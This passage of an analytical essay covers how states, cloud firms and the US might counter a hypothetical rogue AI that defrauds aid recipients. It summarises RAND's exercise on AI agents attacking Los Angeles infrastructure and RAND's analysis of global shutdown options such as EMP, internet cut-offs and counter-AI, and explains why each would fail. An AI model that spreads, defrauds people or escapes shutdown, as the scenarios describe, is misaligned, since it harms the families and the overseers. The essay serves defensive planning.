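A cloud company that withdraws from a country can still close accounts on its own servers. Withdrawal mainly makes it harder for warnings from that country to reach the company. A firm with no customers in a country usually has no office there, no staff who speak the language and no obligation to answer the country's regulator. American companies may also ask a lawyer before they reply to someone in a heavily sanctioned country, as the Hacking Policy Council's questions to the US Treasury suggest.

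Providers' records can also mislead because some customers get services through unofficial channels. If the machines in the local version used one of Sudan's smuggled Starlink dishes, the account would name a buyer in another country. SpaceX could presumably disconnect the dish, but it is unknown whether the company would do so at the request of Port Sudan or of the RSF's rival government.

Withdrawal can also protect residents a little, because a company that blocks all connections from a country makes its services harder to use against them. But the scheme needs only text messages and a payment app, so the families would still be exposed and would lose some of the companies that might have noticed it.

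### The question of who did it

RAND tested how American officials might respond to a much larger incident. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises in which 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials, played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later, the advisers learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

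Participants needed above all to know who was behind the attack. They favoured preparing for a military confrontation if China was responsible, but wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks if it was a rogue AI, and they could not do both. They also concluded that the US government would depend on the owners of affected networks for information, and that it had little ability to shut down selected systems, many of which were imported.

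The exercise is good evidence about which information experienced people would miss most, but it doesn't show how well anyone would detect a rogue AI, because the organisers told the players the answer in the second scene. A collapsed state would need the same information but have far fewer analysts, and its rulers might blame a familiar enemy. When phone service failed in Taiz, the government accused the Houthis within days. Blaming a rival is also politically convenient, and an official who blames a runaway computer program risks ridicule.

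Some measures make sense whoever is responsible. Participants listed protecting essential systems better and isolating data centres that intruders might have reached. Similarly, in the aid scheme, the police can arrest a man for taking money for nonexistent food even if they don't know who sends his instructions. They need to know about the AI only to stop it from hiring somebody else.

### Why a global shutdown is a poor substitute

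Outsiders might consider drastic measures if neither the host state nor the providers could stop an AI that had spread widely. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND paper, examines three measures that the United States might attempt alone and finds serious limits in all of them. It considers only an AI that threatens humanity or the survival of the US government.

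The most violent option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth to damage electronics below with an electromagnetic pulse. Vermeer estimates that one explosion produces a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land, 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150 explosions. Ordinary building materials might protect many computers, but the pulses could badly damage power grids. Other nuclear states could also mistake the explosions for an attack.

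Shutting down the internet would be difficult because it has few central points. One approach is to target the 13 root servers that help computers translate website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them are based in the United States. But other machines keep copies of these addresses, so most names would still work for about a day. Physically disconnecting the internet would involve more than 1,500 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and groups of key cables could disrupt most traffic, but that none of these measures would remove the AI from the computers it already occupied.

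His third option is to release other AI programs, either to use up the computing power the rogue AI needs or to find and delete it. He calls such tools speculative and warns that people could lose control of them too.

Vermeer doesn't analyse local measures, but he suggests that cutting power to a group of data centres or a region might be a better choice than a global measure when authorities can identify the target. Someone would need control of the local power supply to do this, so the failure of global options strengthens the argument for functioning host states. The side effects of global measures would also be worst in places with the fewest alternatives. A global internet shutdown, for example, would disable Sudan's payment app along with the aid scheme.

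### What a weakened state could still do

Even weak governments can usually disconnect networks they control. Sudan's army-led government shut down internet services for school exams, and Iran isolated most of the country during a war. Disconnection would stop the cloud version from reaching the families by internet, but it would also cut the families off from their relatives and money. In the hijacked version, it would separate the country's infected computers from those elsewhere, which would keep running. Gruetzemacher warns that restoring links before removing the threat would bring back the original problem.

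Cutting power works only against the local version, and often works badly, because buildings in countries with failing grids tend to have their own generators. Stopping fuel deliveries to one house would do less harm than blacking out a district that includes a hospital. Gruetzemacher recommends preparing emergency cut-offs, as stock exchanges and nuclear plants do. A poor state could at least decide beforehand who may order a cut and for how long, which would cost almost nothing and help with the step at which officials in Kabul failed.

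Soldiers can seize equipment without any technical knowledge if they know where to go. But if they smash or sell the servers, they lose the best evidence of what was running and whether other copies of the AI exist. A state without its own analysts could store the machines for a foreign team if both sides trusted each other enough for the team to come.

A request for foreign help needs little more than copies of the messages, the account that received the fees and the dates. With these, a payment firm or foreign CERT might trace the cloud account. In Yemen, two offices might send rival requests, and a company could reasonably hesitate to act on either. An aid agency with contacts on each side may have a better chance of getting an answer.

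A radio announcement that genuine charities never charge for a place on a food list would reduce the scheme's income in all three versions, even if the officials who wrote it had never heard of rogue AI. The warning should also reach people in neighbouring countries, since a program can write to families in Darfur and refugees in Chad on the same day.
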